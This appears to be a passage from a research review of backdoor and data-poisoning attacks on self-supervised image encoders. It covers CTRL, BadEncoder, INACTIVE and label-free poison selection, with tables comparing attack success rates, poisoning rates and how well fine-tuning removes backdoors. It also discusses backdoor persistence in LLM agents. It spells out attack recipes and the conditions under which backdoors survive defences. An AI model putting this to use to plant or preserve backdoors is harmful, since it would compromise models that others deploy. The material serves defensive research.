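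Other differences include the downstream classifier, the number of labels and the length of pretraining. When Li and colleagues varied the last two separately, CTRL's ASR rose with more labels and stayed high with longer pretraining, so neither seems to explain the drop, and its cause is still unknown. Because a change of recipe alone can move the ASR by 50 points, a frozen-encoder result from one group is a poor baseline for a fine-tuning result from another.

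### Choosing poisons without labels

The attacks described so far require the attacker to know which images show the target class. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* drops that requirement. Its attacker has a copy of the whole unlabeled dataset, perhaps from running an unofficial download mirror, and can alter up to M of its images.

The simpler of its two methods sorts the images into clusters by their features, using an encoder that is already available, and poisons images from the smallest cluster that has at least M members. The other, contrastive selection, works as follows:

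1. For each image, find the 2M most similar images in the dataset.
2. Add up the similarities of the nearest M and subtract those of the next M.
3. Take the image with the highest score and poison its M nearest neighbors.

A high score means the image is in a tight group separated from other images, and such a group is likely to be a single class. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the images that contrastive selection picked belonged to one class.

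The experiments used a poisoning rate of 0.6% on ImageNet-100 and a true linear probe. They covered Barlow Twins, which matches two views of an image while discouraging different features from carrying the same information, as well as DINO and MoCo v3, two methods introduced for vision transformers.

| Pretraining method | ASR, clustering | ASR, contrastive selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 40.3% | 74.5% |
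| MoCo v2 | 12.3% | 50.4% |
| BYOL | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 19.8% | 73.9% |
| DINO | 21.4% | 55.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 36.8% | 69.8% |

Attacks that poisoned randomly chosen images succeeded about 1% of the time with most methods. With SimCLR, an attacker who knew the true labels and poisoned the same class succeeded 75.0% of the time, almost the same rate as contrastive selection achieved without labels. An attacker who has the full dataset therefore has little need for labels.

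This attacker can't choose the target class. Which class forms the tightest group depends on the images, and the reported ASR is for whichever class receives the most triggered images. The attacker can therefore sabotage a classifier but can't choose a specific error, such as making it read stop signs as speed limits.

Some CIFAR-10 results look stronger, such as the ASR of 98.8% for clustering with SimCLR, but they use a poisoning rate of 6% (about 2,700 of the 45,000 pretraining images), six times the rate in the CTRL and BLTO tests. In the run that produced the 98.8% ASR, 87% of the selected images shared a class. Clustering is unstable, and in some runs that share was only about 20%.

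### When the attacker controls the encoder

INACTIVE, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, has a success rate close to 100% in almost every test. It uses BadEncoder's threat model, in which the attacker releases the encoder. The attacker also knows which augmentations the encoder's makers used, and retrains the encoder together with a second network that adds the trigger. INACTIVE adds two terms to BadEncoder's loss. One moves the colors of triggered images away from those that ordinary augmentations produce, and the other keeps the change hard to see.

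The average ASR was 99.1% across six pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets, and the ASR was 98.7% on an ImageNet encoder that Google had released. The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reports an ASR of 99.95% on the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. This shows that a large encoder can carry a backdoor once someone edits its weights, but not that anyone could have planted the backdoor through its training images.

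*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* also compares INACTIVE with CTRL and BLTO on CIFAR-10, while acknowledging that the threat models differ. The table mixes two training recipes as well. Its figures for CTRL and BLTO match the original ones, so they probably come from the original experiments, whose encoders had about 80% and 90% clean accuracy.

An attacker who controls the encoder's weights can still fail with some triggers. When the same researchers used CTRL's pattern as the trigger in BadEncoder's method, the ASR averaged 29.3% and ranged from 3.3% to 98.0%, depending on the datasets.

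### How many images is 1%?

A poisoning rate of 1% means 500 images on CIFAR-10 and millions on a web-scale collection. The table includes three large collections: Google's private JFT-300M dataset, the captioned images used to train CLIP, and the Instagram images used to train SEER.

| Pretraining data | Images | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 25 | 50 | 500 |
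| ImageNet-100 | 130,000 | 65 | 130 | 1,300 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 650 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 150,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| CLIP | 400 million | 200,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| SEER | 1 billion | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

Attacks weaken quickly as the poisoning rate falls. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues measured false positives on 34.0% of non-target images at a rate of 1% and on 9.3% at 0.5%. At 0.05%, the poisoned encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one. For CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the ASR was 85% at a rate of 1%, close to 50% at 0.5%, and about 24% at 0.1%. A clean encoder scores about 10%.

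If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training images poisoned, an attack on SEER's data would need more than half a million poisoned photos of the target class to have even a noticeable effect. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attacks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 alter every training image of the target class, so the encoder never sees an unaltered example. An attacker can't alter every photo of a class such as Rottweilers on the open web.

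Success may instead depend on the number of poisoned images. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred could be enough in a much larger dataset, and their results allow a rough check. They poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler photos in the full ImageNet, a rate of 0.1%. The same number of poisoned images makes up 1% of ImageNet-100. On the full ImageNet, only 1,013 of 49,950 non-target test images (2.0%) were classified as "Rottweiler", compared with the average of 34.0% on ImageNet-100.

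By that measure, diluting the poison tenfold nearly destroyed the attack. But the full ImageNet has many more dog breeds, and the classifier labeled patched images as several of them. The difference was smaller when measured by lost accuracy. Compared with a clean encoder, the poison reduced accuracy on patched images by a relative 22% on the full ImageNet (from 25.1% to 19.5%) and 32% on ImageNet-100 (from 47.0% to 31.8%). The attack is also easier if the attacker will accept any class in a broad category. When Saha and colleagues spread the same 0.1% over ten kinds of cat, the three most common wrong labels were all cats, with 2,707 false positives between them.

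Results for one target class on one dataset can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned images matters more. None of these data-poisoning experiments used a pretraining set larger than ImageNet's 1.3 million images. An attack on a billion-image set could need anywhere from the few hundred poisoned images that Saha and colleagues suggest to several million.

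## What happens when the whole encoder is fine-tuned?

Full fine-tuning almost completely removed BadEncoder, a backdoor that the attacker trains directly into an encoder before releasing it. It left CTRL, the faint frequency pattern that reaches the encoder through poisoned images, largely working. Surprisingly, the attacker with more control got the less durable backdoor, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that control may have little to do with it.

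Li and colleagues ran the CTRL comparison themselves. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) ran the BadEncoder comparison in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. Saha and colleagues produced a third result by fine-tuning a masked autoencoder after pretraining it on patched images. In the table, the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the labeled downstream images.

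| Attack | Attacker | Pretraining data | Downstream data | Learning rate | Epochs | ASR, frozen encoder | ASR, full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTRL, trigger strength 100 | Data-poisoning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| CTRL, trigger strength 50 | Data-poisoning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) | 67.3% | 65.1% |
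| BadEncoder | Encoder-releasing | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 0.0003 | 1 | 99.8% | 12.7% |
| Patch on a masked autoencoder | Data-poisoning | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 | 0.0005 | 100 | Not reported | 1.7% |

The CTRL settings are marked "assumed" because Li and colleagues give them for training classifiers in general and list none specifically for full fine-tuning. The 1.7% in the last row is the number of false positives divided by the 4,950 test images outside the target class. That row has no frozen-encoder result to compare against, so it can't show the effect of fine-tuning.

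### CTRL on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, pretrained a ResNet-18 on it with SimCLR, and used CIFAR-10 again as the downstream task. At their default test-time trigger strength of 100, full fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 86.3% to 71.7%. At half that strength, fine-tuning barely changed the ASR.

The paper describes the effect of the adaptation method as modest and cites the 2.2-point drop at the weaker strength. At the default strength, the drop is 14.6 points, which doubles the share of triggered images that escape the target class, from 13.7% to 28.3%. Still, an attack that works on seven in ten triggered images is a serious problem for whoever deploys the classifier.

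Li and colleagues' table lists a trigger strength of 30 for the fully fine-tuned model that scored 65.1%, but their text gives 50 for the same result, so the 30 is probably a misprint. If 30 were correct, the backdoor would look even more durable, because the fine-tuned model would have nearly matched the frozen one with a weaker trigger.

A backdoor can also survive because fine-tuning barely changed the encoder. Here, clean accuracy rose from 81.1% to 84.5%, which suggests that this isn't what happened. Some of the gain could be memorization if Li and colleagues took their labeled images from the test set, as they write. But those 500 images are only 5% of the test set, so memorizing all of them would add about one point.

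Even so, the fine-tuning may have been very short. With 50 labels per class, all 500 training images fit in one batch of 512, so each epoch is one update and 20 epochs update the encoder 20 times. If Li and colleagues kept these settings for full fine-tuning, their result is weak evidence about what happens when a user trains on all 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images for many epochs.

The exact size of the drop is also uncertain. With the encoder frozen, clean accuracy is 80.6% at strength 50 and 81.1% at strength 100. The strength of a test-time trigger can't affect accuracy on clean images, so the two results must come from separate training runs. Runs can differ a lot. The 67.3% here and the 36% reported elsewhere for what looks like the same setting are about 31 points apart, more than twice either drop from fine-tuning.

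The evidence that the backdoors survive full fine-tuning is stronger. A classifier on a clean SimCLR encoder assigns 9.9% of triggered images to the target class, and both fully fine-tuned models exceed that rate by more than 55 percentage points.

### BadEncoder on STL10

BadEncoder starts from a clean encoder f and trains a modified copy, f′. Let r be a picture from the target class, x an ordinary unlabeled image, and x + e the same image with the trigger added. With one target picture, the loss that Jia and colleagues minimize is

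L = −avg s(f′(x + e), f′(r)) − λ₁·s(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂·avg s(f′(x), f(x))

Here s is cosine similarity, the averages are taken over the attacker's unlabeled images, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default. The first term moves the embeddings of triggered images toward that of the target picture, while the second and third keep the embeddings of the target picture and ordinary images close to their original values.

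The attack depends on all three loss terms even when the victim freezes the encoder. On STL10, Jia and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.7% with the full loss and 59.2% without the second term. Removing either the first or the third term lowered it to about 9%, no better than on a clean encoder.

All three terms describe the encoder exactly as the attacker leaves it, and nothing in the loss prepares the backdoor for later changes to the weights. INACTIVE has the same gap in its stated goal. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* defines success for a classifier placed on top of the attacker's encoder, with the encoder's weights as released. (Some other attacks do anticipate fine-tuning.)

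Sha and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' code to plant the backdoor in a ResNet-18 that they had pretrained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. They then trained classifiers on STL10, a set of photos that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. With the encoder frozen, the ASR was 99.8%. When they trained the whole model instead, the ASR was 12.7% after one epoch, which took about 14 seconds of GPU time. In Jia and colleagues' tests on the same pair of datasets, a classifier on a clean encoder had an ASR of 10.4%, so almost none of the backdoor's effect remained.

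For fine-tuning, Sha and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with the same learning rate as in pretraining, 0.0003. The learning rate could matter a good deal, since backdoor removal was very sensitive to it in their tests on supervised models.

The 12.7% ASR comes from the first of 200 epochs, when the new classifier had received little training and could have missed the target class for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Sha and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not survive whole-model fine-tuning, so the ASR seems unlikely to recover later, but an ASR from a fully trained model would be more comparable to the frozen-encoder result.

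They also tried STL10 for pretraining, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as downstream tasks, and they report that full fine-tuning always removed the backdoor immediately. That claim is hard to assess for the encoder pretrained on STL10 and adapted to CIFAR-10, because the ASR was only 0.2% with the encoder frozen, whereas Jia and colleagues measured 98.5% for the same pair.

Sha and colleagues take the 0.2% as a sign that BadEncoder is unstable, but it is too low for an attack that simply had no effect, which should score near the clean encoder's 12.3% on this task. An ASR close to zero suggests that nearly all the triggered images went to some other class. The test may have counted the wrong class as the target. Jia and colleagues' default target is "airplane" for CIFAR-10 but "truck" for STL10, and confusing the two would produce a result like this. Whatever the cause, Sha and colleagues measured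 no backdoor for fine-tuning to remove.

On SVHN, the baseline is about 40% rather than 10% because the target class is large. A drop to that level would already mean the backdoor was gone.

The paper's title is also broader than these experiments support. Sha and colleagues tested only one attack on self-supervised encoders, BadEncoder. The other five attacks target supervised classifiers, and none of the self-supervised encoders got its backdoor from poisoned pretraining images.

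### How much of each backdoor remains?

The retained effect puts the two experiments on one scale. Neither group fine-tuned a clean encoder and tested it with the trigger, so the calculation uses 10% as the baseline for both. This is a reasonable stand-in because the frozen baselines are 9.9% for CTRL and 10.4% for BadEncoder. The last column shows how the retained effect changes if the true baseline after full fine-tuning is between 5% and 15%.

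| Attack | Frozen ASR above 10% | Fine-tuned ASR above 10% | Retained effect | Range for a fine-tuned baseline of 5–15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTRL, strength 100 | 76.3 points | 61.7 points | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| CTRL, strength 50 | 57.3 points | 55.1 points | 0.96 | 0.87 to 1.05 |
| BadEncoder | 89.8 points | 2.7 points | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

A negative value means that the fine-tuned model assigned fewer triggered images to the target class than a clean model would.

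The missing baselines can't account for the gap between the two attacks. Variation between training runs is a bigger problem for the CTRL ratios. If the frozen ASR at strength 50 were the 36% that Li and colleagues report elsewhere, the retained effect would be 2.1, which would mean fine-tuning had doubled the backdoor's effect. The difference between 0.81 and 0.96 is therefore too small to read much into. The gap between CTRL and BadEncoder is much more reliable, because only a very large fluctuation would bring CTRL's 65–72% down to BadEncoder's 12.7%.

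The ratio also doesn't show how strong each attack was before fine-tuning. CTRL retains a larger share of its effect at strength 50 than at strength 100, but the weaker trigger still succeeds less often after fine-tuning.

### The masked autoencoder

Saha and colleagues attacked the masked autoencoder with the same ten pairs of target class and patch they used on their other encoders. They fine-tuned the whole network on 1% of the ImageNet-100 labels. On patched test images, the poisoned encoders averaged 82 false positives, compared with 13 for the clean one. Under linear probing, the poisoned MoCo v2 and BYOL encoders had averaged 461 and 1,442.

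The attack raised false positives from 52 to 291 when the target was "gas mask" and from 7 to 87 when it was "pirate ship". But averaged over the ten runs, accuracy on patched images was about 55% for both the clean and the poisoned encoders. With BYOL, the poison had cut that accuracy from 53.2% to 38.9%.

There are two simple explanations for the low count, and the experiment can't tell them apart:

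- The encoder never acquired a strong backdoor, because masked autoencoders don't match views.
- The encoder did acquire a strong backdoor, and full fine-tuning removed most of it.

Saha and colleagues mention both explanations. Their weak results on Jigsaw and RotNet lend some support to the first, but those encoders also recognized ordinary images poorly, whereas the fine-tuned masked autoencoder classified about 64% of them correctly. BadEncoder's collapse shows that the second is also possible, at least for a different kind of attack.

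The masked autoencoder experiments differed from the contrastive ones in two other ways. They used ViT-B, a vision transformer much larger than ResNet-18, and their fine-tuning included strong augmentations that the linear probes did not. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, cutmix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and random erasing blanks out part of an image. All three could plausibly teach a classifier not to rely on a small region such as a colored patch, though Saha and colleagues did not test that.

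The fine-tuning also used a different learning rate for each layer. With a layer decay of 0.65, each layer learns at 65% of the rate of the layer above it, so the first of a ViT-B's 12 blocks learns at less than 1% of the rate of the last. All the weights can change, but the early ones change very little. Sha and colleagues instead describe a single learning rate for the whole model. Both procedures count as full fine-tuning, but they could have very different effects on a backdoor in the early layers.

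Two more measurements would help separate the effect of the pretraining method from that of the adaptation method. The first is the false-positive count for the same poisoned masked autoencoders under linear probing, with enough labels for the classifier to work properly. A count still around 82 would mean the backdoor was weak from the start, while a count of several hundred would mean fine-tuning removed most of it. The second is the count for the poisoned MoCo v2 encoders after full fine-tuning on the same 1% of labels. This would show whether fine-tuning weakens a backdoor that is known to exist, and would need no new pretraining if the encoders are still available.

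### What could explain the gap between CTRL and BadEncoder?

The two experiments' results may differ because of the downstream data, the fine-tuning settings, the trigger or the way the backdoor entered the encoder. The network and the basic pretraining method are unlikely causes, since both experiments used a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

**The downstream data.** CTRL's downstream dataset was the one used to plant the backdoor, while BadEncoder's was new. A new dataset alone doesn't defeat BadEncoder, which reached an ASR of 99.8% on STL10 with the encoder frozen. The same seems to hold for backdoors planted through poisoned data. Sun and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with their generated triggers, BLTO, and measured an ASR of 87.6% to 96.2% on STL10. They write that the victim may "finetune" the model, but they describe no updates to the encoder,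 and their default classifier only compares features, so the result belongs with the frozen-encoder experiments. Some of these triggers might also have fooled a clean encoder.

Full fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor much more when it uses a new dataset, because the encoder then has more to relearn. Sha and colleagues' results on supervised models suggest this. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint overlay, and fine-tuned it on clean CIFAR-10 images. The ASR was still 97.8% after 100 epochs. In another test, they planted a backdoor triggered by a visible patch in a CIFAR-100 classifier. Fine-tuning that classifier on CIFAR-10 lowered the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1% over 100 epochs.

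This comparison has another confound besides the different triggers. When Sha and colleagues changed the dataset, they also replaced the network's final layer, which in a supervised model can carry part of the backdoor. In the CTRL and BadEncoder experiments, the victim always trained a new classifier.

The fine-tuning learning rates of 0.2 and 0.0003 can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues list stochastic gradient descent, in which the size of an update is proportional to both the gradient and the learning rate. Adam rescales the gradient for each weight, so its typical update is about as large as the learning rate itself. Without knowing the gradients, we can't tell which encoder's weights changed more.

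BadEncoder and CTRL may have gone through about the same number of fine-tuning updates. STL10 has 5,000 labeled training images, according to Jia and colleagues. If fine-tuning used the batch size of 256 that Sha and colleagues used for pretraining, one epoch is 20 updates, which is also CTRL's total if the assumed settings are right. (Sha and colleagues give the size of the STL10 training set as 50,000, which would make it 196 updates, but this looks like a misprint.) If both counts are correct, a smaller number of updates doesn't explain why CTRL survived. But BadEncoder's victim saw ten times as many different labeled images in those 20 updates.

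CTRL and BadEncoder differ in both the trigger and when the encoder learns it. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image and was present throughout 500 epochs of pretraining, while the encoder was learning its ordinary features. BadEncoder's trigger is a white square in one corner, which the attacker adds in 200 epochs of extra training after the encoder has learned its ordinary features. A later addition may plausibly be easier to undo, but neither study tests this, and any difference between the two types of attacker could just as well come from the shape of the trigger.

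The most useful experiment would start with three encoders that share one pretraining recipe: a clean one, one poisoned with CTRL, and one with BadEncoder added afterward. Adapting each encoder to both CIFAR-10 and STL10, once by linear probing and once by full fine-tuning, would produce 12 classifiers. The target should be a class that exists in both datasets, such as "truck". Every fully fine-tuned model should use the same optimizer, learning rate, number of labels and number of updates. The clean encoder would provide the baselines missing from both studies.

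If BadEncoder survives on CIFAR-10 and CTRL collapses on STL10, the gap comes from the downstream data. If CTRL survives on both datasets and BadEncoder on neither, the gap comes from the attacks. If both attacks survive on both datasets, or both collapse, the original difference probably came from the fine-tuning settings, and the next step would be to swap those settings between the attacks.

Giving both attacks the same trigger would be harder, because a patch fixed in one corner fails in poisoned data and CTRL's pattern works poorly with BadEncoder's method. Experimenters may have to start with a different trigger for each attack, then vary the trigger within each type of attack.

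They would also need to repeat the pretraining several times, because CTRL's ASR with a frozen encoder can apparently shift by 30 points between runs. One encoder of each kind could show whether a backdoor vanishes, but not whether fine-tuning lowers its ASR by 2 points or 15.

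## Why does fine-tuning erase some backdoors and spare others?

The loss on clean downstream images doesn't penalize the backdoor, so fine-tuning can remove it only as a side effect of other changes to the encoder. Of the factors researchers have deliberately varied, the learning rate has the clearest effect, but those experiments used supervised classifiers, not poisoned self-supervised encoders.

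That leaves the gap between CTRL and BadEncoder unexplained. Both attacks give the trigger features similar to those of the target class, so this similarity alone doesn't explain why CTRL's backdoor is harder to erase.

### What one clean update does to the backdoor

We can define the backdoor loss as the loss a model would have on triggered images if the target class were their correct label. The attack works well when this loss is low. The victim never computes it, but every training step on clean images can change it.

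Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to all the weights, and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss. One step of training changes the weights by −η·g_c, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss then changes by

−η·(g_b · g_c)

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1 and the clean gradient is (2, −1). If the backdoor gradient is (1, 0.5), the inner product is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the backdoor loss falls by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the clean step strengthens the backdoor even though no image carried a trigger. If the backdoor gradient is (1, 3), the inner product is 2 − 3 = −1, and the backdoor loss rises by 0.1.

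The inner product can also be zero, for instance if the trigger works through units that are inactive on every clean image. The weights of those units receive no gradient, so training on clean images doesn't change them.

This derivation comes from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that act as software-engineering agents and assumes the attacker controls the weights before release. The formula applies to any model trained by gradient descent, but the paper's measurements may not hold for vision encoders.

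In one of their models, with 7 billion parameters, clean fine-tuning cut the ASR from 100% to 20%. Before fine-tuning, the inner product was negative, as the formula predicts. They also built variants of the model with different starting values of the backdoor loss but roughly the same agreement between the gradients. After the same fine-tuning, the ASR ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Backdoors of different strengths can all have an ASR near 100% at release, because the backdoor loss can keep falling after the attack already works on every test input.

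The formula describes one small step, and Zhan and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict a whole training run. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and that its clean loss is (w − 3)²/2 and its backdoor loss is (w − 1)²/2. Both gradients are negative at first, so their product is positive and the first steps strengthen the backdoor. But clean training continues past w = 1, where the backdoor gradient changes sign. When w reaches 3, the backdoor loss is 2, up from 0.5 at the start.

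Real models can also depart from the simple prediction. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor whose gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean one still fell from 100% to 70% ASR, while one with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. (These gradients were for the model's internal token features, not its weights, so this isn't a direct test of the formula.)

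### How far can the trigger drift before the attack fails?

The earlier three-feature example shows what partial erasure looks like. Rottweilers have the features (1, 0, 0), laptops have (0, 1, 0), and the trigger starts at the same point as the Rottweilers. Now suppose that fine-tuning rotates the trigger's features by an angle p toward the unrelated third direction, to (cos p, 0, sin p), and leaves everything else in place. A laptop photo that takes a share a of its features from the trigger then has the features

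(a·cos p, 1 − a, a·sin p)

The classifier outputs "Rottweiler" if a·cos p is greater than 1 − a, or cos p > (1 − a)/a. At a = 0.6, the cosine must exceed 0.667, so the attack works up to an angle of about 48 degrees. At a = 0.8, the cosine must exceed only 0.25, so the limit rises to about 76 degrees.

| Angle p | Rottweiler score at a = 0.6 (laptop score 0.4) | Rottweiler score at a = 0.8 (laptop score 0.2) |
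| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.60, attack works | 0.80, attack works |
| 30° | 0.52, attack works | 0.69, attack works |
| 60° | 0.30, attack fails | 0.40, attack works |
| 80° | 0.10, attack fails | 0.14, attack fails |

At 60 degrees, a test with the weaker trigger would suggest that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor, but the backdoor would still work if an attacker made the trigger stronger at test time. The stronger trigger helps by adding more of the target's features and leaving less of the laptop's.

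The attack can also fail without any rotation if fine-tuning makes the encoder better at recognizing laptops. If fine-tuning doubles the strength of the laptop features and leaves the trigger fully aligned with the target, the laptop score at a = 0.6 rises to 0.8 and exceeds the Rottweiler score of 0.6. A stronger trigger restores this attack too, because at a = 0.8 the scores are 0.8 for "Rottweiler" and 0.4 for "laptop".

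It is unclear how much this helps in practice. Doubling CTRL's test-time strength raised the ASR after full fine-tuning by only 6.6 points, and the two ASR values come from separate training runs.

Traces of a backdoor can remain even when the ASR is low after clean training, as Sha and colleagues found with a supervised classifier. Clean fine-tuning lowered the ASR of its BadNets backdoor, which uses a visible patch, from 95.4% to 7.3%. When they trained the model on poisoned data again, the ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level.

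### Larger learning rates erase more

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored supervised classifiers on clean images from the original task, using different learning rates. At the lowest rates, the attack success rate stayed high even after 100 epochs. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell.

The super-fine-tuning schedule is meant to combine the benefits of high and low learning rates. For ten epochs, the learning rate repeatedly rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 over several updates and drops back. After that, the peaks reach only 0.001 so that the model can recover its accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with the Blended backdoor, which ordinary fine-tuning had barely affected, this schedule cut the ASR from 99.8% to 8.1% and left clean accuracy at about 94%.

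The peak needed depends on the amount of clean data. With 10% of the fine-tuning set, a peak of 0.1 left Blended at 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on CIFAR-100. Raising the peak to 0.3 cut the CIFAR-100 figure to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

The learning rate may also explain why two groups' results seem to conflict. Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack and found that ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested the same attack at the same poisoning rate and found that ordinary fine-tuning did remove it. Min, Qin and colleagues used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, at least ten times the 0.001 that Sha and colleagues report.

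A larger learning rate does more than speed up the same process, because otherwise 100 epochs at a low rate would have had more effect. A likely reason is that these classifiers already fit the clean images, so the clean gradients are small and a low rate keeps the weights close to where they started. A high rate moves the weights far enough that the model has to relearn part of the task. A downstream user who puts a new classifier on an encoder starts with large errors and therefore large gradients, so a backdoor might vanish at a lower rate. This is a guess, because Sha and colleagues did not vary the learning rate for BadEncoder.

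### What moves when the encoder changes?

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied how fine-tuning changes clean encoders. Their theory uses a simplified model in which a matrix B turns an image x into features Bx, and a vector v turns those into a prediction. With squared error, each training image x contributes

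2·(prediction − correct answer)·v·xᵀ

to the gradient for B. The update therefore only changes how B treats directions that appear in the training images. If a direction is at right angles to all of them, its features stay exactly as they were, however long training continues.

The argument applies directly to a trigger pattern r that an attacker adds to an image, though Kumar and colleagues did not study backdoors. If r is at right angles to every downstream image, fine-tuning never changes Br. If r overlaps with any of them, fine-tuning can change Br, which may weaken or strengthen the backdoor. In this model, fine-tuning on 500 CIFAR-10 images can change B along at most 500 of the 3,072 independent directions in pixel space, which would leave at least 2,572 where a trigger could survive.

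Deep networks give the trigger much less protection than this. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and measured how far the features of animal photos moved. The average distance was 0.0188 for the kinds of animals in the training set and 0.0167 for other kinds, such as polar bears when the training bears were black bears and sloth bears. The features of unfamiliar images moved almost 90% as far as those of familiar ones, so we shouldn't expect the features of triggered images to stay fixed either.

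Their accuracy results suggest how a backdoor could fade. On data like the training set, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On ten test sets with different kinds of images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3%, while linear probing averaged 66.2%. Fine-tuning had made the encoder lose some useful abilities that the training images didn't exercise, and a backdoor is also an ability they don't exercise.

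Part of the damage comes from the new classifier, which usually starts with random weights, so its early errors change the encoder's weights. When Kumar and colleagues first trained the classifier with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuned everything, the features moved just 0.0011 for familiar animals and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones. If moving the features is what erases a backdoor, fine-tuning this way should erase less of it. The experiments used clean models, so they don't test this prediction.

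Min and colleagues tested the link between feature movement and erasure, but on supervised classifiers. The table averages their CIFAR-10 results over four attacks, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Further training on clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Classifier only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Encoder and classifier, starting from the poisoned classifier | 92.6% | 74.4% |
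| Encoder and classifier, starting from a random classifier | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Encoder only, with a random classifier that stays fixed | 91.8% | 15.1% |

A fixed random classifier forces the encoder to move every class to a new place, which removes most of the backdoor. If the classifier can learn too, it adapts to the features where they already are, so the encoder needs to move them less. The row for a random classifier trained together with the encoder is closest to what a downstream user does. The results behind its average range from 6.7% for one attack to 96.2% for another.

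Min and colleagues' own method, feature shift tuning, starts from a random classifier w and trains everything, but it adds a penalty to the clean loss:

clean loss + α·(w · w_old), with the length of w fixed

Here w_old is the poisoned classifier. The penalty pushes the new classifier away from the old one, and the encoder must shift its features to match. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 0.5% and clean accuracy was 93.1%.

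A self-supervised encoder comes without a classifier, so there is no w_old. The user could perhaps train a linear probe first and push away from its weights, but Min and colleagues did not try this.

### How contrastive backdoors differ from supervised ones

Findings about supervised backdoors may not apply well to contrastive ones. Li and colleagues compared the two in 2023 and argued that a supervised network learns the trigger and the ordinary task separately, while a contrastive encoder learns them together.

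In supervised training, the training loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, reaching zero within a few epochs for some triggers. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace. When flagging 1% of the data, a defense that looks for images whose loss drops unusually fast caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised attack but 2.4% in the contrastive attack.

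A pruning test is more directly relevant to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues removed neurons from the last layer of the encoder, starting with those least active on clean images. Removing about 240 neurons brought the supervised attack's ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. With the contrastive attack, ASR and clean accuracy fell together, and they had to remove almost every neuron to stop the attack.

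By the gradient formula, clean images send little gradient through neurons that they barely activate. A supervised backdoor that depends on such neurons could therefore survive long, gentle fine-tuning, as Blended did. Clean training does reach the neurons that a contrastive backdoor uses, but it can either strengthen or weaken the backdoor because the inner product can have either sign. Training on clean dog photos may strengthen features that the trigger also uses, while training on clean laptop photos makes triggered laptops look more like laptops to the model.

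The sharing isn't complete, though. Li and colleagues also tried a data-free pruning method that removes channels whose output can change unusually sharply when their input changes. It reduced the contrastive attack's ASR to 14.3% and kept clean accuracy at 80.4%, so pruning could remove much of the backdoor without removing the encoder's ordinary features. They also found that triggered images form a much tighter cluster than any ordinary class, so the encoder seems to represent them differently from ordinary Rottweilers, even though they may lie among them.

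### Are shared features harder to erase?

Min and colleagues give the best argument that a backdoor's survival depends on how separate triggered images are from the target class. At poisoning rates of 10% or more, they could bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% by retraining only the classifier. At low rates, this failed completely. Their plots of the Blended attack suggest that triggered images form a separate group at 10%, which a new decision boundary can exclude from the target class, but mix with that class at 1%.

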